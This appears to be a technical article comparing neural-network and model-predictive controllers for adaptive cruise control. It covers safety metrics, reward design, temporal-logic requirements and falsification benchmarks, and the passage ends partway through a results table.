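# Neural-network controllers in adaptive cruise control: safety and performance compared

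## How adaptive cruise control works and how it is scored

Adaptive cruise control is a driver-assistance system that sets a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. Conventional cruise control holds the speed the driver selects. The adaptive version also slows the car when slower traffic appears ahead, and returns to the selected speed when the road clears. Radar is the most common sensor, but *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) also describes systems with lidar (ranging by laser) and cameras. A classical control algorithm usually turns the measurements into an acceleration. Researchers have also trained neural networks to do this, and any comparison of the two depends on the controller's exact task and how testers score it.

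*Intelligent transport systems* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets requirements and test procedures for adaptive cruise control. It covers full-range systems, which can brake to a standstill, and limited-range systems, which work only above a minimum speed. Both are meant for highways. A full-range system must try to stop behind a car it is already tracking, but neither type has to react to stationary objects or to objects moving at less than 1 m/s or a tenth of the equipped car's speed, whichever is greater. A draft fourth edition, which will replace the 2018 text, keeps this exemption.

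### The control task

Engineers call the car under control the ego car and the car directly ahead of it the lead car. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB and Simulink, presents a simple version of the task in its example *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*. Two cars drive in one lane, and the controller does not steer. Every 0.1 s it receives five numbers: the driver's set speed, the chosen time gap, the ego car's speed, the gap to the lead car and the relative speed of the two cars. It then sets the ego car's acceleration, which must lie between −3 and 2 m/s².

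The controller has two modes. When the gap is at least as large as the safe distance, it works in speed control and tracks the set speed. When the gap is smaller, it switches to spacing control and tries to restore and hold the safe distance, which depends on the ego car's speed:

d_safe = d_default + T_gap × v_ego

Here d_default is the distance that should remain at standstill, T_gap is a time in seconds and v_ego is the speed of the ego car. The example uses d_default = 10 m, T_gap = 1.4 s and a set speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h). The safe distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 m at the set speed and 24 m at 10 m/s.

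The formula includes the ego car's speed, so the controller's commands change the safe distance. While the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the safe distance grows by 2.8 m every second. Full braking at 3 m/s² reduces it by 4.2 m every second, so a controller can end a distance violation (any moment when the gap is below the safe distance) by braking, even before the gap starts to grow. In the MathWorks run, the ego car starts at 20 m/s, 40 m behind the lead car, which is 2 m more than the safe distance of 38 m. It accelerates at full throttle for about three seconds, then more gently because the lead car is slow to pull away. The lead car then alternately speeds up and slows down, and the ego car switches in and out of spacing control.

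The minimum distance of 10 m plus 1.4 s times the speed is a choice, not a physical law. *Time Shift Governor-Guided MPC with Collision Cone CBFs* (Kee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule of thumb: the distance in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, or 1.8 times the speed in m/s. At 30 m/s, the first rule requires 52 m and the second 54 m. At 10 m/s, they require 24 m and 18 m, so a car following at 20 m violates the first and satisfies the second. Counts of distance violations are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same rule.

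### Classical and learned controllers

The classical controller in the MathWorks model uses model predictive control (MPC), which solves a small optimisation problem ten times a second. A model of the two cars predicts how speed and gap would change under different sequences of accelerations, and the algorithm picks the sequence that comes closest to the targets within the constraints. The car carries out only the first acceleration in that sequence before the controller recalculates from new measurements. With the default settings on MathWorks' reference page for this controller, *Adaptive Cruise Control System*, the prediction covers 30 steps of 0.1 s, or 3 s in all, and the constraints include the safe distance and limits on speed and acceleration.

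An explicit constraint is an advantage for safety, but it depends on the prediction. If the lead car brakes much harder than predicted, there may be no permitted acceleration that keeps the safe distance, so the optimisation problem has no solution. For this reason, Kee and colleagues added a component to their controller that shifts the lead car's predicted path in time, so that the ego car responds as if the lead car were at an earlier point on the road.

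A neural controller calculates the acceleration from the measurements without running the optimisation while the car is driving. It passes the measurements through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, using weights set during training.

In imitation training, engineers record how another controller, often a model predictive controller (MPC), or human drivers accelerate in different situations. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights until its output is close, on average, to the recorded acceleration. The network learns to imitate the recorded behavior, including gap-keeping, but it doesn't enforce the constraints that the MPC enforced at every step. Those constraints influence the network only through the recorded data.

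Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The controller drives in a simulator and improves by trial and error. Four terms describe the method:

- The state is what the controller receives at each step, such as speeds and distances.
- The action is its output, here the acceleration.
- The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each action, according to a formula that the engineers have written.
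- The policy is the rule that leads from state to action. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* applies the method to the same two cars. DDPG, short for deep deterministic policy gradient, is an algorithm for continuous commands such as an acceleration; TD3 and SAC are two others that often appear in this research. DDPG trains two networks together. The actor holds the policy, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action in the long run, and the algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Training runs for 500 episodes of up to 60 s, and the lead car's starting position varies at random from one episode to the next. The reward at each step is

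r = −(0.1 × e² + u²) + M

where e is the difference between a reference speed and the ego car's speed, u is the previous acceleration command, and M is 1 if the speed is within 0.5 m/s of the reference and 0 otherwise. The reference is the set speed as long as the gap is large enough. Below the safe distance it becomes the lead car's speed or the set speed, whichever is lower.

The gap affects this reward only through the choice of reference speed. Suppose the ego car follows 20 m behind the lead car, both at a steady 25 m/s. The safe distance is 45 m, so the ego car is 25 m too close. Its speed error and acceleration are still zero, so it receives a reward of 1 at every step, the highest the formula allows. A collision ends the episode but carries no penalty. The network does not receive the gap as an input either; its three inputs are the speed error, the accumulated speed error and the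 ego car's speed. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of classical and neural controllers, uses the same car model with a reward that penalizes a gap below the safe distance. Knowing only that a controller was trained with reinforcement learning therefore tells a reader little about how much weight it gives to distance.

### Measures of safety and performance

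All the usual measures apply to the closed loop, in which the controller and car run together and each of the controller's actions changes its next input. The safety measures concern the gap to the car ahead.

The minimum gap is the smallest distance between the cars during a run. ISO measures this distance from the rear of the car ahead to the front of the car behind. Simulations are often cruder. The MathWorks model, for example, subtracts one car's position from the other's and leaves out the length of the cars, so a calculated gap of 3 m could be a crash if the positions refer to the middle of each car.

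The time gap, which many papers call headway, is the gap divided by the ego car's speed. It is easily confused with T_gap, the setting in the safe-distance formula. Because the formula adds 10 m for standstill, a car that keeps exactly the safe distance with T_gap = 1.4 s has a measured time gap of 52/30 = 1.73 s at 30 m/s and 24/10 = 2.4 s at 10 m/s.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the ego car's speed minus the lead car's. It is how long the cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds. When the gap is not closing, the value is infinite. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to work by Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most used of its kind. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, consider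 it well suited to car-following but warn that it captures only one aspect of danger. They recommend using several measures together to find the critical situations in highway data.

Two further measures count whole runs. The collision rate is the share of runs in which the cars touch. The share of runs without a distance violation is stricter, because a run fails if the car drops below the safe distance even once. Both depend on the lead-car behaviour the testers chose and on the number of runs. If 100 independent runs produce no collision, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

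Performance has its own set of measures:

- Tracking error is the difference between the actual speed or gap and its target, usually as an average over the run.
- Distance travelled in a fixed time exposes a controller that stays safe by crawling. Song and colleagues guard against the extreme case with a requirement that the ego car reach at least 1 m/s at some point.
- Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and serves as a measure of comfort.
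- Recovery time is the time a controller needs to return to its target, or to the safe distance, after a disturbance.

A paper that computes jerk from the controller's commands will report a rougher ride than one that computes it from the car's motion. If a controller jumps from full acceleration to full braking in one 0.1 s step, the command changes by 5 m/s², so the command's jerk is 50 m/s³. The car responds with a lag, which the MathWorks model represents with a time constant of 0.5 s, so the jerk a passenger would feel peaks at 10 m/s³.

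Performance also includes traffic flow, measured by how many cars a lane can carry and how well stop-and-go waves are damped. Shorter gaps increase a lane's capacity but reduce safety. If cars 5 m long follow one another at 30 m/s with gaps of 52 m, about 1,900 pass a given point each hour. With gaps of 40 m, 2,400 pass, but every car is following closer than the safe distance.

### Where the measures disagree

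The following situations use the MathWorks values for the safe distance. Each is a single moment in a run.

| Ego speed | Lead speed | Gap | Safe distance | Time gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 40 m | 52 m | 1.33 s | 8 s |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 10 m | 52 m | 0.33 s | infinite |
| 30 m/s | 10 m/s | 60 m | 52 m | 2.0 s | 3 s |

An ego car can clearly violate the safe distance while in little immediate danger. For example, if it is travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a lead car at 25 m/s, it is 12 m short of the safe distance. However, its time to collision looks comfortable at 8 s, and its time gap of 1.33 s is only just under the 1.4 s setting. If the lead car holds its speed, the ego car can match it by braking at 3 m/s² for less than two seconds, losing about 4 m of the gap.

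If the ego car follows the lead car at a gap of 10 m and both travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. A test that recorded only these two measures would rate this as perfectly safe. But if the lead car brakes to a stop and the ego car brakes equally hard 0.5 s later, the ego car travels 15 m during the delay and so needs 15 m more than the lead car to stop, which is more than the 10 m gap. If both brake at 3 m/s², they collide after about 7 s at a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, a minor bump. If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego car, with the same delay, can manage only 3 m/s², they collide after little more than 2 s at about 8 m/s. A collision rate counts these two crashes equally because it doesn't measure severity.

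The slow lead car in the last row shows the opposite fault. The gap of 60 m exceeds the safe distance by 8 m and the time gap is a generous 2 s, but the ego car is closing at 20 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to slow to the lead car's speed, so it hits the lead car even if it brakes fully at once. The safe-distance formula misses this danger because it includes only the ego car's speed. The time to collision, 3 s, does reveal it.

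### Requirements as formulas

A controller has to be safe throughout a run, and researchers need a way to write down such a requirement so that a computer can check it. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced a formal language for this purpose, now known as signal temporal logic. Its building blocks are comparisons between a measured quantity and a threshold. Words such as "and", "or" and "not" join them, and operators such as "always" and "eventually" say when they must hold. For cruise control, Song and colleagues write the main safety requirement over a run of 50 s as

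always, from 0 to 50 s: d_rel ≥ d_safe

where d_rel is the gap. Recovery can take the same form: whenever the gap falls below the safe distance plus 0.2 m, it must be back above that line at some moment within the next second.

A run either satisfies such a formula or violates it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, developed the robustness value, which also measures by how much. The calculation starts from the margin of each comparison. For "gap ≥ safe distance" the margin is the gap minus the safe distance, which gives −12 m, −42 m and +8 m for the three moments in the table. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the rules for combining margins. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest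 value over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the margin during a run goes from 6 m to 2 m, then to −1.5 m and back to 4 m, the robustness value of the "always" requirement is −1.5 m. The run satisfies the requirement if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive.

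The word "always" means that the requirement applies at every moment of a run. At the moment in the table, the car that approaches slow traffic has a margin of +8 m, but by the collision the margin has fallen to about −33 m, even with full braking all the way. The run therefore fails the requirement, even though the formula for the safe distance ignores the lead car's speed.

The robustness value reflects only the worst moment of a run, so a car that comes 1 m too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stays 1 m too close for half a minute. The value also depends on the units used when a requirement combines different quantities. If a car stays 3 m above the safe distance and 0.4 m/s below the set speed, the value for both conditions together is 0.4, the smaller of the two margins. With speed in km/h, the same drive scores 1.44.

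The value usually shrinks gradually as a run gets closer to a violation, which makes it useful for testing. A program can vary the lead car's behaviour, keep the variations that lower the value, and continue until the value turns negative or time runs out. Engineers call this search falsification, and it can find failures that a hundred random runs miss.

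## The case for learned controllers

Engineers who favour neural controllers for cruise control argue that a trained network computes its command quickly and needs no exact model of the car. They also argue that its reward can weigh several goals at once, and that the network copes with delays that a simple model leaves out.

The claim that learned controllers run faster is the easiest to check. Mandl (2024) explains in *Speed Control in the Presence of Road Obstacles* that training takes a lot of computing but running the trained model is fast, while the computation a model predictive controller (MPC) does on the road grows considerably with the system's complexity. Recent measurements are consistent with this. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026), which deals with intersections, a network took 0.71 ms per step on average and an MPC took 38 ms. In *Autonomous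 Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used one-tenth-scale cars with an embedded computer, the network took 0.206 ms and an MPC-based controller took 13.2 ms.

The network is thus more than fifty times faster, but both MPCs take well under the 100 ms available per command in a cruise controller that issues ten commands a second. The network's speed therefore mainly saves on hardware. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) write in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* that real-time computing is no longer a significant challenge. Networks are also not faster than every classical method. In *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026), a study of traffic control on road networks, a controller with a simple feedback law ran faster than its counterpart with a neural network.

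The second claim is that learned controllers take less design effort. An MPC needs a prediction model, a prediction horizon and a weight for each goal, and Abdelkarim, Hamadeh and colleagues (2025) call choosing the weights and horizons by hand for cruise control a significant challenge. Reinforcement learning needs no prediction model, but its training simulator still contains a model of the car. Agyei and colleagues make a narrower case for learned controllers. They argue that well-tuned classical methods remain highly competitive on standard tasks, and that learning promises most where a system is hard to model, strongly nonlinear or subject to constraints nobody can anticipate. Following one car in one lane is fairly close to a standard task.

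A learned controller's reward can combine several goals in almost any formula, whereas an MPC's cost function has to suit the algorithm that minimises it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Hybrid PPO–DQN for Multi-Objective Adaptive Cruise Control in Eco-Driving*, trained a cruise controller with and without an economy mode and found that the reward design changed how it drove. But an MPC can also balance several goals, so a fair test has to give both controllers the same ones.

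### A direct comparison with MPC

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, set up such a test. They gave a DDPG controller and an MPC the same equations, the same cost function and the same ten commands a second. Three quantities describe the situation: the gap error e, which is the gap minus its target; the speed difference e_v, which is the lead car's speed minus the ego car's; and the ego car's acceleration a. The target gap follows the safe-distance formula, with T_gap = 1 s. The three quantities change at these rates:

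rate of e = e_v − T_gap × a

rate of e_v = −a

rate of a = (u − a) / τ

Here u is the commanded acceleration, between −3 and 2 m/s², and τ = 0.1 s describes how quickly the car responds. The equations assume that the lead car holds its speed. τ is a rounded average from three drives in a much more detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius hybrid.

The cost of each step of 0.1 s is, to a very close approximation,

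c = ⅓ × ( |e| / 15 + |u| / 3 + |jerk| / 50 )

with e in metres, u in m/s² and jerk in m/s³. The exact formula rounds off the corner of each absolute value, because the MPC's solver would not converge otherwise. DDPG received the negative of this cost as its reward. One difference remained: DDPG discounted future rewards by 1 percent per step, which it needs for stable training, and the MPC did not.

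Lin and colleagues left hard constraints, such as a minimum gap, out of both controllers because reinforcement learning could not guarantee them. This made the costs comparable but removed the MPC's main safety feature.

Each training episode lasted 20 s and started with a random gap error between −5 and 5 m, speed difference between −5 and 5 m/s and acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s². Training ran for a million steps and took 37 minutes on a desktop computer. Because DDPG produced a slightly different policy each time, the researchers trained it three times and kept the policy with the lowest cost in testing, which makes the result look slightly better than a typical run would.

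As a benchmark, the researchers had a solver optimise each whole episode at once. When the car started 5 m too far back, behind a lead car driving 5 m/s faster, DDPG's cost was 2.6 percent above this optimum. The MPC's result depended on how far ahead it predicted. Its cost was almost fifteen times the optimum with a horizon of 2.7 s, 2.2 percent above the optimum with 2.8 s, and equal to it with 5 s. The researchers used 5 s from then on.

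The long horizon made the MPC slow. Simulating this episode in Python took 0.7 s with the network and 181.7 s with the 5 s MPC. If the test lasted 20 s, as in training, the MPC needed about 0.9 s for each command, nine times as long as a car could allow. The 2026 timings suggest that much of this delay came from the software and hardware rather than from MPC itself.

In the main result, which covers 75 starting points within the training range, DDPG's cost averaged 5.8 percent above the optimum, while the MPC's was within 0.1 percent of it. Another 75 starts simulated a car cutting in, with gaps 10 to 20 m too short, a situation absent from DDPG's training. In these tests the MPC still matched the optimum, but DDPG's cost rose to 17.2 percent above it, and the excess was larger for starts farther from the training range.

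### What an episode cost leaves out

The episode cost is the sum of the costs of every step in a run. At each step, this cost function adds 1/45 for each metre of gap error and 1/9 for a command of 1 m/s². Being 5 m too close therefore adds as much as a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² over the same time. Being 5 m too far away adds the same amount, although only being too close brings the car nearer to a crash.

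Summing the gap penalty over time hides the worst moment. A car with a steady gap error of 0.5 m for 20 s accumulates a penalty of 2.2, and so does a car that holds its target gap perfectly except for one second at 10 m too close.

The average over 75 runs also hides how much the runs differed. If the optimal cost is the same in every run, an average excess of 5.8 percent could mean that every run was 5.8 percent above the optimum, or that 74 runs were optimal and one had more than five times the optimal cost. A near-optimal average cost is good evidence of economical driving, but it puts no useful limit on how small the gap became in the worst run.

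The simplified equations cannot represent a collision, because they contain neither the gap itself nor the ego car's speed. The network receives the same number for a gap error of −20 m whether the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s or 10 m/s. At 30 m/s, that error leaves at least 10 m of clear road, but at 10 m/s it means that the cars overlap, unless the standstill distance is more than 10 m.

### Delays and model errors

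The strongest results for the network come from tests in which the car's behavior did not match the equations. Lin and colleagues first added a delay between command and response: 0.1 s for electric cars, 0.2 s for cars with combustion engines or hybrid drives, and 0.4 s for trucks. Up to 0.2 s, the two controllers had similar costs. At 0.4 s, the MPC began to oscillate and its cost rose sharply, while the DDPG controller settled without a lasting error.

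They then tested both controllers in the detailed Prius simulation, which includes a 0.2 s delay, switches between electric and hybrid driving, and limited engine power. When the ego car started at 15 m/s or less, the results were again similar. When it started at 25 m/s behind a lead car at 30 m/s, the Prius reached its power limit and the MPC's command made a large jump, but DDPG's did not.

In the last tests the lead car followed three standard speed profiles from American fuel and emissions testing. Its speed now varied, contrary to the equations. DDPG had the lower cost in all three:

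| Speed profile | MPC's extra cost over DDPG | Largest gap shortfall, DDPG | Largest gap shortfall, MPC | Strongest negative jerk, DDPG | Strongest negative jerk, MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52.2% | 0.9 m | 0.6 m | −2.8 m/s³ | −13.7 m/s³ |
| City | 7.5% | 1.3 m | 0.8 m | −6.8 m/s³ | −24.0 m/s³ |
| Aggressive | 22.2% | 2.2 m | 1.2 m | −22.6 m/s³ | −31.3 m/s³ |

In every profile, the network gave a smoother ride than the MPC but let the car come closer to the lead car. The shortfalls are small for a controller with a 1 s time gap, and nothing in these runs suggests danger. Still, the ranking by cost is the reverse of the ranking by smallest gap relative to the target. The paper gives figures for the largest shortfall only for these tests, and it gives none for time to collision or collision rate.

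It is uncertain how far the advantage carries over to other controllers, because the MPC was a basic one. Lin and colleagues point out that versions built to tolerate disturbances might do better, and an engineer who knows that a car responds after 0.2 s can include the delay in the prediction model. They suggest that DDPG's tolerance comes from the algorithm allowing for randomness in how one state follows another. They offer this only as a qualitative idea, and the equations they trained on contained no random disturbances.

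Simulations of other machines also suggest that tolerance of model error depends on the system and the kind of error. Agyei and colleagues compared four learning algorithms with a classical optimal controller on a simulated chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, and an underwater vehicle. One of their measures was the delay margin, the extra delay a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. On the spring system, the learned controllers had larger margins, 0.25 to 0.52 s against 0.17 s. The classical controller had the larger margin on the underwater vehicle, 0.69 s against 0.32 to 0.42 s, and on the reactor. But when the researchers combined limits on the actuators with dynamics missing from the model, the classical controller became unstable while all four learned ones stayed stable.

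### A comparison with PID control

MPC is a demanding baseline. In *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and PID Controllers*, Bravetti, Borriello and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bologna chose a simpler and very common one, the PID controller. Its command is a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One PID controller set the throttle from the speed error, and another set the brake from the inverse of the time to collision. They tuned both by hand. A set of rules switched between cruising, following, braking and standing still.

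The learned version also had two parts, both neural networks. The researchers trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The first network held the target speed. The second handled following and braking, and received only the safe distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle. When training the second network, the researchers started the ego car at up to 150 km/h, at the safe distance behind a car that was no faster, and let episodes continue after a collision.

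Bravetti and colleagues conclude that the learned controller outperformed PID, particularly in complex situations, and handled both following and stop-and-go driving. They see an advantage in its having learned to brake from distance alone. But neither the second network's inputs nor the safe-distance formula includes the lead car's speed. If the following car is travelling at 30 m/s with 60 m of clear road ahead, the network receives the same inputs whether the lead car is doing 30 m/s or 10 m/s, although only the slower lead car calls for hard braking.

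The reward for this second network is also questionable. The penalty for too long a gap grows with the excess, so a car 20 m too far back loses 2 points. But for too short a gap, the printed formula divides 10 by the shortfall in metres, so a car 1 m too close loses 10 points and a car 20 m too close loses only half a point. That may be a misprint. If the program used the formula as printed, a car already too close could raise its reward by moving even closer.

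The study plots speed and control behaviour but does not report collision rate, smallest gap or time to collision. It shows that a fairly simple learned controller can drive in CARLA, but gives little basis for deciding which of the two controllers is safer.

### Watching the car behind

A network can easily take in more measurements. Chen, Gong and Yang (2025) used this in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* to address a danger that cruise control usually ignores. If the ego car brakes hard, the vehicle behind may hit it, especially if that vehicle is a truck with weaker brakes. Their DDPG controller receives eight inputs: the gaps in front and behind, and the speed and acceleration of all three vehicles.

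A collision brings a large negative reward, for example −3,000. At every other step the reward is

r = C − w_front / g_front − w_rear / g_rear

where C is a constant, the two w are weights, and each g is a distance to a neighbouring vehicle after allowances for vehicle length and a minimum gap. With equal weights and allowances, the reward is highest when the ego car sits halfway between its neighbours. This makes sense in an emergency stop, where the only safe place may be a narrow space between two vehicles. It differs from ordinary cruise control, because the ideal front gap no longer depends on speed. When a vehicle behind comes closer, the halfway point moves forward, and the reward draws the ego car towards the lead car. In one simulated cut-in, the ego car even accelerated at first while the lead car was braking, to escape a truck behind it, and then braked in time to avoid both.

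In the main test, the front and rear vehicles each had 20 braking levels, from 0 to 7.5 m/s². The researchers ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 40,000 runs, and counted a gap below 2 m as a collision. The learned controller avoided collisions in 99 percent of cases and the baseline in 36.77 percent.

Much of that difference comes from the baseline, which has no spacing control. It holds its speed until the time to collision with the lead car drops below 1.4 s, then brakes at 7.5 m/s². Suppose two cars drive at the same speed with 18 m between them, about the spacing Chen and colleagues used in training, and the lead car brakes at 7.5 m/s². The time to collision takes 1.2 s to fall to 1.4 s. The ego car then brakes just as hard, but it has already travelled for 1.2 s without slowing. Above 15 m/s, it covers more than 18 m in that time, so it hits the lead car. An ordinary adaptive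 cruise controller would keep a longer gap at such speeds and brake sooner.

The test supports monitoring the vehicles both ahead and behind more than it supports neural networks over classical control, since an MPC could also take the rear gap into account. Collision rate is the only safety measure with figures in the comparison, which gives none for time gap, time to collision, crash severity or comfort. If the 99 percent refers to all 40,000 runs, about 400 of them still ended in a collision.

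### A comparison on recorded traffic

Tayab, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Objective Adaptive Car-Following Framework for Autonomous Connected Vehicles*, also compared DDPG with MPC, but used real lead-car behaviour. They took 12,541 car-following episodes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and used 70 percent for training and 15 percent for the final test. The reward combines safety, time gap, fuel use and comfort, with a penalty whenever the time to collision falls below 4 s.

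The learned controller had no collisions. Its average time to collision was 8.45 s, compared with 5.67 s for the MPC and 6.12 s for the human drivers, and it used 5.4 percent less fuel than the MPC. Its average jerk was 0.12 m/s³, compared with 0.34 m/s³ for the human drivers. Of the comparisons described here, this one comes closest to showing that a network does better on both safety and performance.

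Two features of the design weaken the safety result. Tayab and colleagues kept a separate collision-avoidance check active in training and testing, so the absence of collisions is a result for the network and the check together. They also used an average time to collision, which, like an average cost, can hide one moment of 0.5 s among many comfortable ones. This average also depends on how the calculation treats infinite values. The MPC scored below the human drivers on this measure, so the researchers may not have tuned it carefully.

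## What a head-to-head benchmark found

Lin, Bravetti, Chen, Tayab and their colleagues each compared one learned controller with one baseline, on measures of their own choosing. Song and colleagues built a broader test, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2022. It covers nine simulated systems from seven industries. Each system has a classical controller, and the researchers trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to replace it. For cruise control, they held an MPC and three networks to the same five requirements, then ran automated searches for lead-car behaviour that would make each controller fail.

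### The four controllers

The simulation is the MathWorks model with the same safe-distance formula, and the baseline is MathWorks' MPC. The lead car's acceleration is the only external input, so testers vary it between runs.

The three networks differ in their training algorithms: DDPG, TD3 and SAC. TD3 adds a second critic to DDPG and uses the lower of the two value estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC adds a reward for randomness in the policy's actions, so that the policy tries more options during training.

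Each network receives five inputs: the set speed, the gap, the relative speed of the two cars, the current safe distance and the ego car's speed. MathWorks' own DDPG example does not use the gap as an input. Each network has four hidden layers, with 64, 128, 256 and 64 units, and outputs an acceleration.

The reward combines the penalty for a gap below the safe distance with a bonus when the ego car's speed is close to its target. The target switches between the set speed and the lead car's speed, much as in MathWorks' example. Training episodes last up to 30 s, while test runs last 50 s. From about the 130th episode, the car lasted the full 30 s.

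Song and colleagues tried various algorithms, network settings and rewards and kept the best variants. Lin and colleagues got a different policy each time they trained DDPG, so the benchmark's results are for three particular networks. Another TD3 network trained the same way might do better or worse.

### The five requirements

Each requirement is a formula in signal temporal logic and has its own score over the test runs. In the table, d_rel is the gap, d_safe is the safe distance and v_set is the set speed.

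| Requirement | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | always, 0 to 50 s: d_rel ≥ d_safe | share of runs that satisfy it |
| Soft safety | always, 0 to 50 s: v_ego ≤ v_set | average and largest speed error |
| Steady state | from some moment on, for 40 s: d_rel ≥ d_safe + 0.2 m | share of moments that meet the condition |
| Resilience | whenever d_rel < d_safe + 0.2 m, then within 1 s: d_rel ≥ d_safe + 0.2 m | share of lapses that end in time |
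| Liveness | at some moment, 0 to 50 s: v_ego ≥ 1 m/s | share of runs that satisfy it |

Hard safety, steady state and resilience all concern the distance to the car ahead. Liveness, which is meant to rule out controllers that make the car crawl, is a very weak test. If a run starts at 20 m/s, as in the MathWorks example, every controller satisfies it immediately.

Soft safety is the only requirement that deals with speed tracking, and its formula restricts only driving above the target speed. A car that drives at 25 m/s when the driver has chosen 30 m/s satisfies it. The researchers describe the score as the average error between the car's speed and its target, which would include driving too slowly. But their definition counts only moments that violate the formula so, read strictly, the score measures only driving above the target speed.

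### A hundred random runs

Song and colleagues generated 100 random lead-car signals and simulated each controller with them. None of the four controllers broke the safe distance, and all did equally well on steady state, resilience and liveness. They differed only in speed error, where the MPC had the smallest average.

The learned controllers therefore did not track better in this benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that DDPG had a lower cost than MPC when the lead car's speed varied, but their cost function combined gap error, acceleration and jerk, and their MPC had no distance constraint. The two results are compatible, and neither supports a general claim that networks track better.

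The perfect safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because 100 runs without a failure still allow, at 95 percent confidence, a true rate of about 3 percent. If a controller violates the safe distance in a fraction p of all such runs, the probability of seeing no violation in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)^100. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5 percent chance comes from

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

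The bound is about one run in 34 or, at 50 s per run, one violation per 28 minutes of driving. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

This bound also applies only to lead cars that behave like those in the test. Random signals rarely contain long, hard braking. If a program picked the lead car's acceleration independently at five points in a run, all five would fall in the hardest-braking tenth of the range only once in 100,000 runs. Real drivers brake that way when a traffic jam appears ahead. Song and colleagues concluded that random sampling could not distinguish the controllers on hard safety, so they turned to falsification.

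### How falsification works

Falsification treats testing as an optimisation problem, with the robustness value as the quantity to minimise. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The program describes the lead car's acceleration over the whole run by a few numbers and chooses their first values at random.
2. It simulates the run and calculates the robustness value (for hard safety, the smallest margin during the run).
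3. If the value is negative, the run is a counterexample and the search ends.
4. If not, the program changes the numbers in a way that earlier results suggest will lower the value, and simulates again until its budget runs out.

The procedure treats the controller as a black box, so it works in the same way for an MPC and for a network.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) illustrates the first two steps with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. The requirement is that the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 s. The search adjusts ten numbers. Seven set the throttle at evenly spaced moments over 50 s, three set the brake, and the program fills in the values between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 s, so the robustness value is 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points gives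 120.2 and a value of −0.2, so this input is a counterexample.

Search methods differ in how they choose the next signal. Song and colleagues used four, two from each of the widely used tools Breach and S-TaLiRo:

- Global Nelder–Mead (Breach) keeps a small set of candidate signals and repeatedly replaces the worst one, starting from several places.
- CMA-ES (Breach) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them.
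- Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) makes small random changes to one signal and sometimes accepts a change for the worse.
- SOAR (S-TaLiRo), short for stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart, begins again elsewhere when a search stops making progress.

A search can reach a dead end, where every small change to the signal raises the robustness value although a violation exists elsewhere. Accepting a worse signal helps it escape. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of simulated annealing that keeps a change raising the value by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If a change raises the smallest margin from 3 m to 4 m, the program keeps it 61 percent of the time at T = 2, but less than 1 percent of the time at T = 0.2. The search therefore explores widely at first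 and less widely later.

### Which controllers the searches broke

Each search was limited to 300 simulations. The researchers ran each search 30 times because the methods involve chance. The table shows how many of the 30 runs found a violation of hard safety.

| Search method | MPC | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nelder–Mead | 3 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| CMA-ES | 16 | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
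| SOAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 120 | 21 | 2 | 41 | 11 |

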